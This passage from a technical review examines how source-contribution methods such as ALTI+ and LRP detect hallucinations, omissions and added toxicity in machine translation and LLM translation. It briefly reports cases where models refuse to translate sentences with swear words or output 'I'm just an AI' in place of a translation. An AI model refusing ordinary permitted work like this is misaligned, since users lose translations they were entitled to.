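This result didn't carry over to HalOmi, where Dale and colleagues found that Wass-Combo, the attention-based detector, performed close to chance. Huang and colleagues report that it scored only 65 even for German–English. A faulty copy of the method is unlikely to explain this, since Dale and colleagues' version of Wass-to-Unif matched the original score on the original data, and their other versions came within two points.

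In NLLB-200, most heads gave about 75% of their attention to the EOS token, which could hide differences among the other tokens. But when Dale and colleagues removed that token and rescaled the rest, Wass-to-Unif's score rose only from 49 to 55. They conclude that attention is a poor substitute for attribution. Replacing LRP with attention weights in Xu and colleagues' classifier lowered its AUC by 21 to 28 points, which supports this conclusion. HalOmi's many small hallucinations may also help explain Wass-to-Unif's low score, though ALTI+ averaged 74 on the same data.

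Neither HalOmi nor Huang and colleagues' comparison includes Xu and colleagues' classifier, so it is unknown whether staticity measured with LRP would generalize across languages better than attention did.

In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) reused the original German–English model and data and examined all six decoder layers. They added a detector called routing consistency, which identifies the source token that gets the most attention at each step and computes the entropy of these choices. The entropy is 0 if the same token gets the most attention at every step.

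| Detector | Fully detached AUC | Strongly detached AUC | Repetitions AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing consistency | 95.7 | 67.2 | 50.8 |
| Wass-to-Unif, measured at each step | 93.7 | 62.9 | 56.8 |
| Wass-to-Data | 80.1 | 77.0 | 79.0 |

In fully detached hallucinations, the same source token tended to rank first at almost every step. In hallucinations generally, attention moved an average of 0.082 between steps, compared with 0.124 in correct translations. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' account of staticity, although their own attention weights showed the reverse for hallucinations that weren't repetitive.

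For fully detached hallucinations, Wass-to-Unif had an AUC above 93 in the second to fifth decoder layers but only 75 in the last. For repetitions, its AUC in the last layer was 37, so more concentrated attention there was a sign of a better translation. The 2022 detectors also use the last layer, but their version of Wass-to-Unif measures something different. Onyshchuk and colleagues calculate the distance at each step and then average it, so a decoder that moves from token to token with sharply focused attention gets a high score, whereas the 2022 version would give it 0. Attention in the last layer is sharply focused in correct translations too, which would explain why the score is a weak detector there.

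Onyshchuk and colleagues also found that when decoders hallucinated, their attention was unusually concentrated already at the first decoding steps. They suggest that a detector could flag the hallucination before the translation is finished, but they didn't test one.

The 2026 study doesn't show whether the method works more widely, because its translations come from the same corpus as before, and the fully detached hallucinations in that corpus repeat a few dozen sentences. Its 2,882 "confirmed-correct" translations also outnumber the 2,048 that the annotators had judged correct, so they seem to include over 800 with less serious errors.

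The method transferred poorly to summaries of news articles. It averaged 57.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for a trained detector, even though Onyshchuk and colleagues chose its threshold on the test data. They point out that a summary can misrepresent a passage even when the model attends to the right words.

### Hallucinated words

HalOmi's annotators marked individual hallucinated words, so Dale and colleagues could test detectors on single words as well as on whole translations. Scoring single words avoids averaging over a whole translation, which hides short invented phrases. They scored each token by its source contribution or its log-probability, and gave each word the worst score among its tokens.

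| Method | Languages with much data | Languages with little data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 87 | 69 | 78 |
| Log-probability | 73 | 66 | 70 |
| OTTAWA | 78 | 59 | 70 |

The table shows the AUCs that Huang and colleagues report for hallucinated words. ALTI+ does best here, although log-probability did better on whole translations. One possible reason is that a single correct word can have a lower probability when it has good synonyms, an effect that partly cancels out over a sentence.

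Counting individual words may also favour ALTI+. A fully hallucinated translation of 12 words counts as 12 cases, while an invented name counts as one or two. Complete hallucinations therefore carry more weight in the word test, and ALTI+ detects these best.

Dale and colleagues also compared each token's log-probability with the value it would have if the source were empty:

contrast = log P(y_t | y_<t, x) − log P(y_t | y_<t, empty source)

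Suppose, with invented numbers, that "you" has a probability of 0.9 after "Look around" when the model sees the German sentence and 0.5 when it doesn't. The contrast is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, 0.59, so the German made the word more likely. If "helpful" has a probability of 0.6 after "The staff were very friendly and" with or without the source, the contrast is 0, although the ordinary log-probability would indicate that the model was fairly confident.

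The contrast worked better than ordinary log-probability for detecting hallucinated words in well-resourced languages. It resembles Ma, Li and Koehn's comparison with a decoder that couldn't see the source, but it uses the same decoder both times, so Voita and colleagues' objection to training a second one doesn't apply. Unlike a source contribution, the contrast isn't a share of a total, so it doesn't have to fall just because the prefix gains influence.

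The contrast can understate the source's support for a correct word that is also easy to guess from the prefix. The "of" in "because of" would get a value near 0 even if the source fully supported it. An empty source is also an unusual input, so the model's probabilities in that case may not reflect its predictions from the prefix alone.

ALTI+ tends to raise false alarms at the ends of words and sentences, where the source contribution is often low even in good translations. Taking the lowest score within each word makes these false alarms more noticeable. If the pieces of a long word have source contributions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the word gets 0.3, although its average is 0.47. Comparing each token's source contribution with the usual level for its position in the sentence and within the word might remove many of these false alarms.

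Log-probability instead tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model has the most options. The two methods therefore make different mistakes. Dale and colleagues found that combining them with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, detected hallucinated words noticeably better than either method alone.

### Omissions

An incomplete translation can have a normal source contribution, since every word in it may follow the source. In HalOmi, the ordinary ALTI+ score averaged 48 at detecting omissions, which is no better than guessing. Dale and colleagues therefore proposed a transposed score, ALTI^T, which measures how much the translation uses each source token on average. If some source tokens contribute little to any word of the translation, the model may have left them out.

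With T tokens in the translation and S in the source, the two scores are

ALTI = (1/T) × sum of R_t(x_i) over all t and i

ALTI^T = (1/S) × sum of R_t(x_i) over all t and i

The sums are identical, so

ALTI^T = ALTI × T/S

Dale and colleagues define ALTI^T in words, without a formula, but their examples fit this equation. "Kemet.", which the model left unchanged in Spanish, scored 0.69 on both measures. For "Bye,", translated as "Hasta luego, amigo.", ALTI was 0.58 and ALTI^T was 1.02, which is too high for a share alone but possible for a share multiplied by a length ratio. Facebook Research's *ALTI+*, the documentation for a public version of the code, doesn't define the transposed score, so the equation is based on the paper's description and examples.

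The documentation does contain a case that shows how the formula works. A German sentence of 12 tokens praises a breakfast buffet, and the model's translation, "The staff were very friendly and helpful.", has 9 tokens. Its average source contribution is 0.403, so ALTI^T would be 0.403 × 9/12 = 0.30. (The correct translation has an average of only 0.473, which is below the 0.5 or more that the documentation tells users to expect.)

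A translation that stops halfway has a low ALTI^T even if its average source contribution is normal. If that average is 0.5 and the source has 20 tokens, a translation of 20 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 10 tokens scores 0.25. In Dale and colleagues' English–Spanish examples, dividing ALTI^T by ALTI gives the approximate ratio of translation length to source length.

| Translation | ALTI | ALTI^T | T/S |
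|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a whole sentence about a tomb | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Leaves out "point" and "just" | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Leaves out "in a way" | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| Correct, "Jeez." as "Dios mío." | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Correct, "Kemet." | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Correct, a sentence about Larry Grayson | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

In these examples, the ordinary score varies by a factor of about 1.3 and the length ratio by more than 2, so ALTI^T depends mostly on the length ratio. It identified the first two omissions but missed "in a way", because the Spanish sentence was longer than the English one even without that phrase. It also wrongly flagged "Dios mío.", a correct but short translation.

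These examples are hand-picked, but the overall results agree with them. Across all 18 directions, ALTI^T averaged 77 for omissions, the best result in Dale and colleagues' comparison. A score that was no better than chance rose by 29 points when multiplied by T/S. The length ratio alone might have done nearly as well, and it requires no access to the translation model. Dale and colleagues don't report testing it, so it is unclear how much the token contributions add.

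Huang and colleagues point out that length works well on these data partly because many of the omissions are translations that end too early. These early endings may also explain why the attention-based Wass-Combo averaged 71 for omissions, despite being so poor at finding hallucinations. When a translation ends early, the later part of the source probably receives unusually little attention.

When Dale and colleagues weakened the model's cross-attention, ALTI^T dropped from 77 to 62. Perhaps the weakened model more often left out content without shortening the translation. OTTAWA, which counts source words with no match in the translation, depends less directly on length and averaged 79 for natural omissions.

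Adding up a source token's ALTI^T contributions over all steps shows which parts of the source the translation neglects. A length ratio can't rank the words in a sentence because it is the same for all of them. HalOmi also used an alternative method, which reverses the direction of translation and calculates how probable each source word is given the finished translation. Both methods averaged 78 for omitted words, and combining them gave better results here too. Dale and colleagues appear to have pooled words from different sentences, so length could still affect these figures. Ranking the words separately within each sentence would remove its effect.

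## Source contribution when a language model translates from a prompt

Most large language models have only a decoder. To get a translation, the user writes a prompt and the model continues it. A prompt might contain "German: Guten Morgen." and "English: Good morning." as an example, followed by "German: Schaue um dich herum." and "English:". A good model continues with "Look around you."

In a decoder-only model, the same self-attention blocks process the example, the source sentence and the model's own earlier output (the prefix) as a single sequence. The analyst therefore has to separate source from prefix, whereas cross-attention does this in an encoder-decoder model. The instruction, the start symbol and labels such as "German:" also receive shares of the total contribution, so the source contribution depends on how the analyst classifies them.

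A language model also mixes information differently from an encoder, which processes only the source sentence. Each position in the language model takes in information from itself and everything before it, so the vector at "dich" may contain some information from "Guten Morgen". ALTI handles these mixtures as it does in an encoder.

### The same source share from two failures

When the prompt contains examples, a low source contribution no longer implies a high prefix contribution. The invented shares below divide the context into three parts.

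| Output | Examples | Source | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Copy of an example's translation | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stock phrase that continues from its own first words | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A detector that flags source contributions below 0.3 would catch both the copy and the stock phrase but couldn't distinguish them. The distinction matters because replacing the example might fix the copying but would probably do little about the stock phrase. If the detector left out the examples and compared only source and prefix, the copy would look almost normal, because the source's share would be 0.50, compared with 0.62 in the ordinary translation and 0.25 in the stock phrase.

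A correct translation could also have the shares in the second row. If an example in the prompt is nearly identical to the source sentence, the model can reasonably take most of its translation from that example.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Source Context*, describe a failure like the one in the third row. They applied a modified version of ALTI to Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, which they prompted with an instruction but no examples. The Chinese source meant "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say sorry", but the model wrote "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." "Sorry" contributed heavily to almost every later word, while the corresponding source words contributed little.

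Zhang and colleagues built their test set of about 1,000 sentences per translation direction by selecting translations in which the source contributed little compared with the prefix. The low source contributions they measured on this set are therefore partly a result of the selection, and this case doesn't show how common such failures are.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct these failures. One method, contrastive decoding, chooses each token using a contrast like the one Dale and colleagues used to detect hallucinated words, but with an adjustable penalty for tokens that are probable without the source. Another increases the attention to the source. Annotators compared the results on 100 sentences, including 64 for which the model's original translation was hallucinated, and Zhang and colleagues report that each method reduced hallucinations by a factor of at least 2.5. Neither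 method changed translation quality much on ordinary test sentences.

### Contributions from five examples

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, studied prompts that contain examples. They compared the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with Tower, a version of it trained further on 20 billion tokens. A third of this text was parallel data (sentences paired with their translations), and the rest was text in single languages. They also tested Tower-Mono, trained further only on text in single languages, and TowerInstruct, trained to follow instructions for translation tasks.

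The models translated sentences from the 2022 WMT test sets between English and German and between English and Russian, with more than 1,000 sentences for each direction. Every prompt contained five example translations related to the source sentence, in random order. Zaranis and colleagues divided the context into the source side and the target side of each example, the source sentence and the prefix. They used ALTI to calculate each token's contribution, added up the contributions within each part and averaged the totals over the generated tokens.

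In Tower, the source sentence contributed more than either the source or the target side of any example in the prompt throughout the translation. The prefix contributed more as it grew, and the source sentence contributed less at the end, much as in encoder-decoder models.

The examples in the prompt, especially the first ones, contributed more to Llama-2's translations than to Tower's. Tower-Mono was trained without the parallel data and resembled Llama-2, which suggests that the parallel data caused this difference. Zaranis and colleagues think a model trained on translations has less need to learn the task from the prompt.

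### Earlier examples and the effect of position

Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In Llama-2 and Tower-Mono, the first example had the highest contribution in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The contributions of all five examples also fell in exactly descending order far more often than the one in 120 prompts expected by chance.

The calculation itself could produce some of this pattern. Suppose a model has three positions and two layers, and in each layer every position draws equally on itself and the positions before it. After one layer, the third position has taken a third from each token. After two layers, the first token's share is 0.61, the second's 0.28 and the third's 0.11, even though each layer weighted the available positions equally. The first token gains because its information also arrives through the second and third positions.

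*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) argues that real networks have this bias too, because later tokens repeatedly take in vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports that a similar layer-by-layer calculation, adjusted for residual connections, closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of models and data. So the staircase is probably not just an artefact. But *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that such attention-based calculations show how information moves through a network rather than how much it affects the prediction.

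To test whether position alone explains how much each part of the prompt contributes, Zaranis and colleagues put a task description before the examples. The description contributed much less than the examples did, despite coming first. This is good evidence that content matters, but the description was a single short sentence, and the contributions were totals over each part's tokens, which put short parts at a disadvantage. Contributions per token would give a fairer comparison.

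Another test replaced the last example with the source sentence and its correct translation, so the model only had to copy. This considerably reduced the preference for early examples, particularly in Tower, but in the models without parallel training the first example still had the largest contribution much more often than expected by chance.

Chitale, Gala and Dabre (2024), however, found in *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* that the examples closest to the test sentence mattered most. They added noise to some examples and left others clean, using Llama 2 and other models of about the same size, and they recommend placing the cleanest examples closest to the test sentence. A large contribution from an example under ALTI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that translation quality depends on it.

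### The two sides of an example

The source side of each example in the prompt contributed more to the translation than the target side, whichever language was the source. Zaranis and colleagues interpret this as showing how the models use examples, but position and length might explain much of it.

Each example in the prompt puts the source side first. When the models translated from English into German, the contributions ranked in the same order as the prompt, starting with the first source side, then the first target side, then the second source side and so on. Position alone could produce that ranking. From German into English, every source side contributed more than every target side, which position can't explain. But Llama-2's tokeniser probably splits German into more pieces than English, and more pieces mean a larger total contribution. Putting the target side first in each example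 would show whether the source side still contributes more.

Another possible explanation is that information mixes between positions. The model's vectors at "Good morning." can contain information from "Guten Morgen.", which comes before it. If a later word draws on those vectors, ALTI attributes part of their contribution to the German.

Changing the examples again gives a different result from attribution. Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, scrambled the word order on either the source or the target side of the examples and measured translation quality with COMET-QE on 100 sentences. For GPT-3.5 translating from English into German, the score was 34.2 with intact examples, 35.2 with scrambled English and 25.5 with scrambled German. Chitale and colleagues also found that noise on the target side usually did more harm, although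 some of their models were also sensitive to noise on the source side.

These results don't directly contradict the attribution results. A scrambled sentence still contains the same words and might contribute as much as before. An example may help mainly by providing a sample of well-formed German, which scrambling destroys. ALTI also counts information from the examples that doesn't affect the next word. Running ALTI on the scrambled prompts would show whether contributions change when quality does.

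The two approaches agree better about instructions. Chitale and colleagues found that models given clean examples still translated into the right language, though slightly less well, even when the instruction described another task. This is consistent with the small contribution of the task description.

### Copied examples and detection

In one German–English case, Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word instead of translating the source sentence. The source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example. As the output grew, the source sentence's contribution fell and the contribution of the example's source side rose steeply. Llama-2 translated the same sentence correctly from the same prompt, and the contributions followed the usual pattern.

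Zaranis and colleagues tested whether low source contribution could be used to detect fully detached hallucinations, which they labeled using a larger language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They calculated AUCs for only three combinations of model and translation direction because the others had at most five hallucinations each.

| Model and direction | Fully detached hallucinations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
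| Tower, German–English | 11 | 97.3 |
| Tower, English–Russian | 10 | 88.7 |
| Llama-2, English–Russian | 23 | 52.3 |

The results for Tower are close to those for encoder-decoder models, but the result for Llama-2 is no better than guessing. This gap may be due more to the kind of hallucination than to the model. Zaranis and colleagues report that a low source contribution was particularly good at predicting exact copies, and Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of examples, while Llama-2's were not.

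With only ten or eleven hallucinations, a single one could change Tower's AUC by 9 or 10 points. No human checked the labels, although earlier work had found that the labelling model performed about as well as existing detectors.

Exact copies are also the easiest failures to find without attribution, because a simple program can compare the output with the examples in the prompt. Source contribution would be more useful if it also caught partial or reworded copies, but the study doesn't report separate results for those.

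False alarms are a risk when an example closely resembles the source. In some correct translations, the source contributed little at first and more later, while in the failure described above its contribution kept falling. The direction of change might separate copying from legitimate use of an example better than the average contribution does, but this needs testing.

Larger tests would need a great many translations. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) ran ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama-2, on 500,000 English news sentences. An external quality model flagged 39 of the German translations (about 0.01%) and 2,192 of the Chinese ones (0.46%) as hallucinations. At the German rate, collecting 100 hallucinations would take almost 1.3 million sentences. Quotation marks,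 web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucinations more likely, so choosing sentences that contain them might reduce that number.

### New kinds of unsupported text

Language models also add text that the older taxonomy doesn't describe well. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, examined such additions at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. Some outputs were refusals to translate a sentence because it contained swear words. Others began with a phrase like "Sure! Here is a possible translation", or included an explanation of why a fraction such as "1/3" needed no translation.

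The hardest additions to detect were only a word or two long. For example, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's programme. The addition is fluent and plausible, but the source doesn't name a country. Some additions help the reader, such as the full form of an abbreviation.

Nobody seems to have measured source contributions for these cases, and there are reasons to doubt they would be low. A model that refuses to translate because of swear words is responding directly to the source. The model probably added "North Korea" because of the source words "nuclear" and "missile", together with what it learned in training. Even if the added words had a low source contribution, an average over the whole sentence would hide it.

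Some failures occur because the model doesn't start translating. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, looked for internal signals in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, that are active when it receives a translation request. Doubling the strength of one such signal reduced the hallucination rate for English–Chinese from 19% to 10%. Switching off a group of these signals in one layer raised the rate by about 48 percentage points. Their broad definition of hallucination included empty output, refusals and text in the wrong language. A model that merely repeats the source sentence would count as hallucinating, yet its source contribution would probably be high.

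### Current models and access to their internals

No published study appears to have measured source contribution in the leading language models of 2026. The results for Llama-2 and Tower come from models with 7 billion parameters, and Zaranis and colleagues leave open whether larger models or other model families behave the same way.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) is the most closely related recent work. It examined four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, looking for attention heads that help with words whose translation depends on context, such as "it", which can be "er", "sie" or "es" in German. The researchers used gradients to identify promising heads, then forced those heads to attend to the relevant word and checked whether accuracy improved. How strongly a head normally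 attended to that word was not a reliable guide to the model's performance. The study doesn't calculate the source's total share of the influence on the translation.

Computation is one obstacle to testing larger models. Zaranis and colleagues had to leave out examples whose prompt and translation together exceeded 400 tokens. A 400-token sequence has about 80,000 pairs of positions in which one can draw on the other, and ALTI needs a transformed vector for each pair in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, or about 2.6 million vectors. The earlier encoder-decoder example needed roughly 7,000.

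Customers of a commercial service can't run ALTI or LRP on a closed model, though the company that owns the model could. ALTI needs the model's weights, its attention weights and the vectors inside every layer, and LRP also has to pass relevance through the network. Customers receive only text and sometimes token probabilities.

Outsiders can still change the prompt and observe the output, as Raunak and colleagues did with GPT models. If a service returns the probabilities of the translated words, outsiders can also check how far those probabilities fall when the source sentence is missing. If they have only the source and the translation, they can look for translated words that have no counterpart in the source. Vasileva and Sim did this with a word-alignment tool because they had no attention weights for the translations they evaluated. They flagged only runs of at least two or three unmatched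 words to avoid too many false alarms, so their method misses one-word additions. These tests can show that a translation depends on the source or contains unsupported text, but they don't measure source contribution as ALTI or LRP would.

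## What a low source contribution shows about a failure

The case for using source contribution to detect hallucinations looks almost true by definition. Dale and colleagues reason that hallucinations are detached from the source, so a low source contribution should identify them. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The content of a hallucination is unrelated to the source sentence.
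2. If the content is unrelated to the source, the source did little to produce it.
3. Methods such as ALTI+ and LRP measure how much the source did to produce the output.

If all three are true, hallucinations have a low source contribution. But a detector relies on the converse, that translations with a low source contribution are hallucinations. This doesn't follow, because word endings, closing punctuation and some target languages also lower the source contribution.

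### Content with no counterpart in the source

HalOmi's annotators had to distinguish hallucinated words from mistranslated ones. Dale and colleagues told them to compare a wrong word in the translation with the words of the source. The word counted as hallucinated only if it had no common category of meaning or semantic connection with any source word, and the annotator could think of no reasonable theory that linked them.

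Annotators answer these questions by reading the text, so they may miss a connection the model made or imagine one it didn't. In one case, the English sentence said that a hockey player had 2 goals and 2 assists in Washington's 5–3 win over the Atlanta Thrashers. The Chinese translation said that he had won two awards at a match in Atlanta but hadn't received any award. The annotators marked only the part about not receiving an award as hallucinated, presumably because they saw the two awards as a mistranslation of the two goals.

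The average ALTI+ scores of Dale and colleagues' English–Spanish examples show how the argument fares on particular translations.

| English source | Spanish translation | Hallucinated part | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A garbled date and time, "2010-11-0104:56" | A sentence about a social security bill | All of it | 0.23 |
| ":Oh" | "¿Por qué no lo haces?" ("Why don't you do it?") | All of it | 0.37 |
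| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." | "amigo" | 0.58 |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío." | None | 0.58 |
| A sentence about a former Speaker of the House | Correct, but with two extra words | "de Representantes" | 0.64 |
| A sentence about Larry Grayson | Correct | None | 0.64 |

No score threshold could separate the translations with invented content from those without it in these examples. "Hasta luego, amigo." has an invented word and "Dios mío." is correct, but they have the same score. The sentences about the Speaker and Larry Grayson also have the same score as each other. Another translation left out "in a way" but added nothing, and it scored 0.52, lower than any of the partly hallucinated ones.

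Averaging explains part of the problem, and scoring each word separately might reveal "amigo". It might not reveal "de Representantes", and arguably it shouldn't. The lower house of the US Congress is the "Cámara de Representantes" in Spanish, so "U.S." and "House" in the source support adding those words, even though no English word matches them directly. In this case, a normal source contribution seems to describe the translation more fairly than the annotators' label does.

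The argument is much stronger when the whole translation is hallucinated. The two such translations in the table score 0.23 and 0.37, far below the rest. But these examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often such cases occur.

### Unrelated output that depends on the source

A source sentence can influence a translation without supporting the translation's meaning. Suppose a model wrote the same sentence about hotel staff whenever the German mentioned a view, and never otherwise. The German would completely determine when the model wrote that sentence, even though their meanings were unrelated.

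Something similar may happen in real hallucinations. The German sentences, one about a view and one about a breakfast buffet, both became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." All three sentences could come from a hotel's website or a guest's review. The German may therefore have helped to determine which stock phrase the model began, and the model may then have completed it from the prefix.

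In that case, the average source contribution would still be low. If the first of nine tokens had a source contribution of 0.8 and the other eight had 0.3, the average would be 0.36. The low score would correctly indicate that most of the tokens depended mainly on the prefix, but it wouldn't show that the same hallucination would have appeared with a different source.

The best defence of the second premise is that it works in practice for complete hallucinations. In the German–English data, ALTI+ separated fully detached hallucinations from other translations almost perfectly. It therefore seems reasonable to accept a weaker version, that unrelated content usually draws less on the source, at least after its first few words. The main evidence against even this version is that Xu and colleagues, using LRP, found a slightly higher source contribution in hallucinations provoked by disturbing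 the source.

### Weighing the ALTI+ and LRP results

The German–English result is stronger evidence about ordinary output, because professional translators identified the hallucinations and nobody had altered the model or its input. Xu and colleagues instead relied on altered source sentences and BLEU thresholds.

But Xu and colleagues' experiment has the advantage of comparing each hallucination with a good translation of nearly the same sentence, so differences in length or subject can't explain much of the result. Dale and colleagues compared translations of different sentences, and many of their fully detached cases were stock phrases.

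The two results contradict each other only if the claim is that all hallucinations have a low source contribution. If LRP measures the source contribution correctly in the provoked cases, that claim is false, but a low source contribution could still be typical of natural hallucinations that consist of stock phrases.

The most useful experiment would run LRP on the 3,415 annotated German–English translations and ALTI+ on Xu and colleagues' roughly 2,200 pairs. If LRP also showed a low source contribution for the natural hallucinations in the first set, and ALTI+ also showed a high source contribution for the provoked ones in the second, the kind of hallucination would explain the conflict. If LRP gave high values on both sets and ALTI+ gave low values on both, the difference between the methods would explain it. A mixed result, such as agreement only on the natural cases, would suggest that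 one method handles disturbed sources badly.

Running LRP on the German–English set looks feasible. It would take about 22 backward passes per translation, or about 75,000 in total, which is roughly as many as Voita and colleagues needed for three or four of their experimental conditions.

Comparing natural hallucinations with correct translations of the same sentences would also help. Translating again with dropout, as Guerreiro and colleagues did, often produces a correct version. Researchers could then feed both versions through the original model and compare their source contributions, which would give natural hallucinations the same kind of control that Xu and colleagues had.

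### Whether the measurements are faithful

Even if both methods agreed, they could be wrong about what drives the output. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it matches what people expect. A map that links each German word to its English translation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on something else.

In a 2026 experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight attribution methods by giving a teacher model's contribution maps to smaller student models. Each map had a score for every pair of a source token and a target token. They trained each student on 220,000 sentence pairs and compared its translations with those of a student that had no maps.

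The researchers had the student reproduce a human translation in one setup and the teacher's own translation in the other, which they present as the test of faithfulness. The table gives BLEU scores for German–English, with the maps multiplied into the encoder's attention.

| Maps given to the student | Human translation | Teacher's translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 75.4 |
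| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 |
| Layer Gradient × Activation | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 |

These large gains don't mean that the students became better translators, because the maps could reveal some of the answer, such as its word order. Each map came from the translation that the student had to produce, and the student received it during testing as well as training. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. Random maps lowered the BLEU score for human translations from 25.8 to 23.0, so the useful maps contained information about how the sentences correspond.

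They also trained another network to reproduce the maps. For human translations, the better this network reproduced a method's three highest-ranked source tokens, the more that method helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. The test may therefore favour maps that a Transformer can easily learn. If a model reached a translation in a messy way, a faithful map would be messy too and might help the student less than a tidy alignment.

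The study doesn't test the balance between source and prefix, and adding ALTI+ or LRP wouldn't change this. The maps cover only source tokens, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescale each column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose three source tokens contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to one word, and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 to another. The source contribution is 0.6 for the first word and 0.3 for the second, but both columns become 0, 0.5 and 1, which removes the difference a hallucination detector needs.

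Attention weights were among the best maps for the students, but the attention-based detector in HalOmi was close to chance at finding hallucinations. A method can identify which source word corresponds to a translated word without showing how much the model relied on the source.

### Removing or replacing the source

ALTI+ and LRP analyse the calculation the model performed for one source and one prefix. They don't show what the model would have done with a different source. Researchers have to change the source and run the model again to find that out.

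Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe two common measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model becomes less confident without the tokens that a method ranks highest. Sufficiency tests whether those tokens alone are enough. For a translated word w, they can take the form

comprehensiveness = P(w | whole source) − P(w | source without the top tokens)

sufficiency = P(w | whole source) − P(w | top tokens only)

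Suppose that "you" has a probability of 0.9 with the whole German sentence, 0.4 without "dich" and 0.85 with only "dich". Comprehensiveness is 0.5, so removing "dich" lowers the probability a lot. Sufficiency is 0.05, so the other German words add little. If a method had ranked "dich" highest, both results would support that ranking.

These measures test how a method ranks source tokens. Testing the source contribution itself requires replacing the whole source while keeping the translation fixed. Dale and colleagues' contrast with an empty source does this, but an empty source is an unusual input. Replacing the source with other real sentences of similar length would be more natural:

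dependence = log P(y_t | y_<t, x) − average over x′ of log P(y_t | y_<t, x′)

Here x is the original source and each x′ is a replacement. If a word is as probable with each replacement as with the original, the dependence is 0. A method that gives the source a contribution of 0.4 at that point would be counting information that doesn't affect the word.

This test could also help resolve the conflict between ALTI+ and LRP. In Xu and colleagues' example, a model translated a misspelled English sentence about Republicans into a Chinese sentence about managing comments. If replacing the misspelled sentence with other English sentences made that Chinese sentence much less probable, the source did determine the output, and the high contribution LRP assigns to it would be correct. If the probability hardly changed, that contribution would be too high.

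Replacing a single source word can test whether the model used that word's meaning. If "windows" in the source becomes "doors", a faithful translation should change in one place. A translation that changes completely, or not at all, is suspicious even if "windows" had a high contribution.

Such tests also have weaknesses. If two source words each give enough information, removing just one changes nothing, even if the model uses both. Deleting words can also break the sentence, and the model may react to that rather than to the missing information. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, earlier translation studies altered important source tokens and measured the change in log-probability or BLEU. Nobody seems to have published a large test of this kind for the total source contribution in ALTI+ or LRP.

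### High source contributions and wrong meanings

Source contribution can't measure correctness. Suppose someone swapped the labels "hot" and "cold" in a model's output vocabulary, so that the model wrote "cold" whenever it would have written "hot". The calculation leading to that word would be unchanged, so ALTI+ and LRP would both give the same source contribution as before, even though the translation would now mean the opposite of the source.

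Less artificial errors can also occur when a source token contributes but the model doesn't translate its meaning. The vector for a source word may carry information about its position, grammar and general topic as well as its meaning, so a model could use the topic of a rare adjective to choose another adjective with a different meaning. It could also draw heavily on a name while copying it into the wrong alphabet.

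A mistranslation can therefore have a high source contribution. A method that gives hallucinations low scores and mistranslations normal ones might be able to tell the two apart. Researchers at Meta had a practical reason to try this in two studies.

### Insults and vulgar words added in translation

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report that introduced NLLB-200, examined what it calls added toxicity, where a translation contains an insult, obscenity or similar expression that the source doesn't. The researchers made lists of such words in 200 languages and searched the model's translations for them. In the FLORES-200 test set, they found possible cases in an average of 0.80% of translations out of English and 0.27% of those into English. Some may be false alarms, because many listed words are offensive only in certain contexts.

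In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) then used ALTI+ to investigate why this happens. They translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200. The sentences came from templates that combine a description with a noun, as in "I am a disabled parent," and none contained a word from the lists.

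They suspected two causes, hallucination and mistranslation, and gave an example of each. In the hallucination, the French translation of "I love being chubby." contained a vulgar noun that corresponded to nothing in the English. In the mistranslation, the model translated "gangly" in "Hi! I'm a gangly child." as a Catalan insult meaning "bastard". The source contribution was lowest in the hallucination, higher in the mistranslation and highest in a correct translation.

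To apply this distinction to the whole dataset, Costa-jussà and colleagues treated a word with a source contribution below 40% as much more likely to be hallucinated. Of the toxic translated words that ALTI+ matched to the English description, 45.6% had a source contribution above 40%. They concluded that mistranslation may cause many of the toxic words and that the rest may be related to hallucination.

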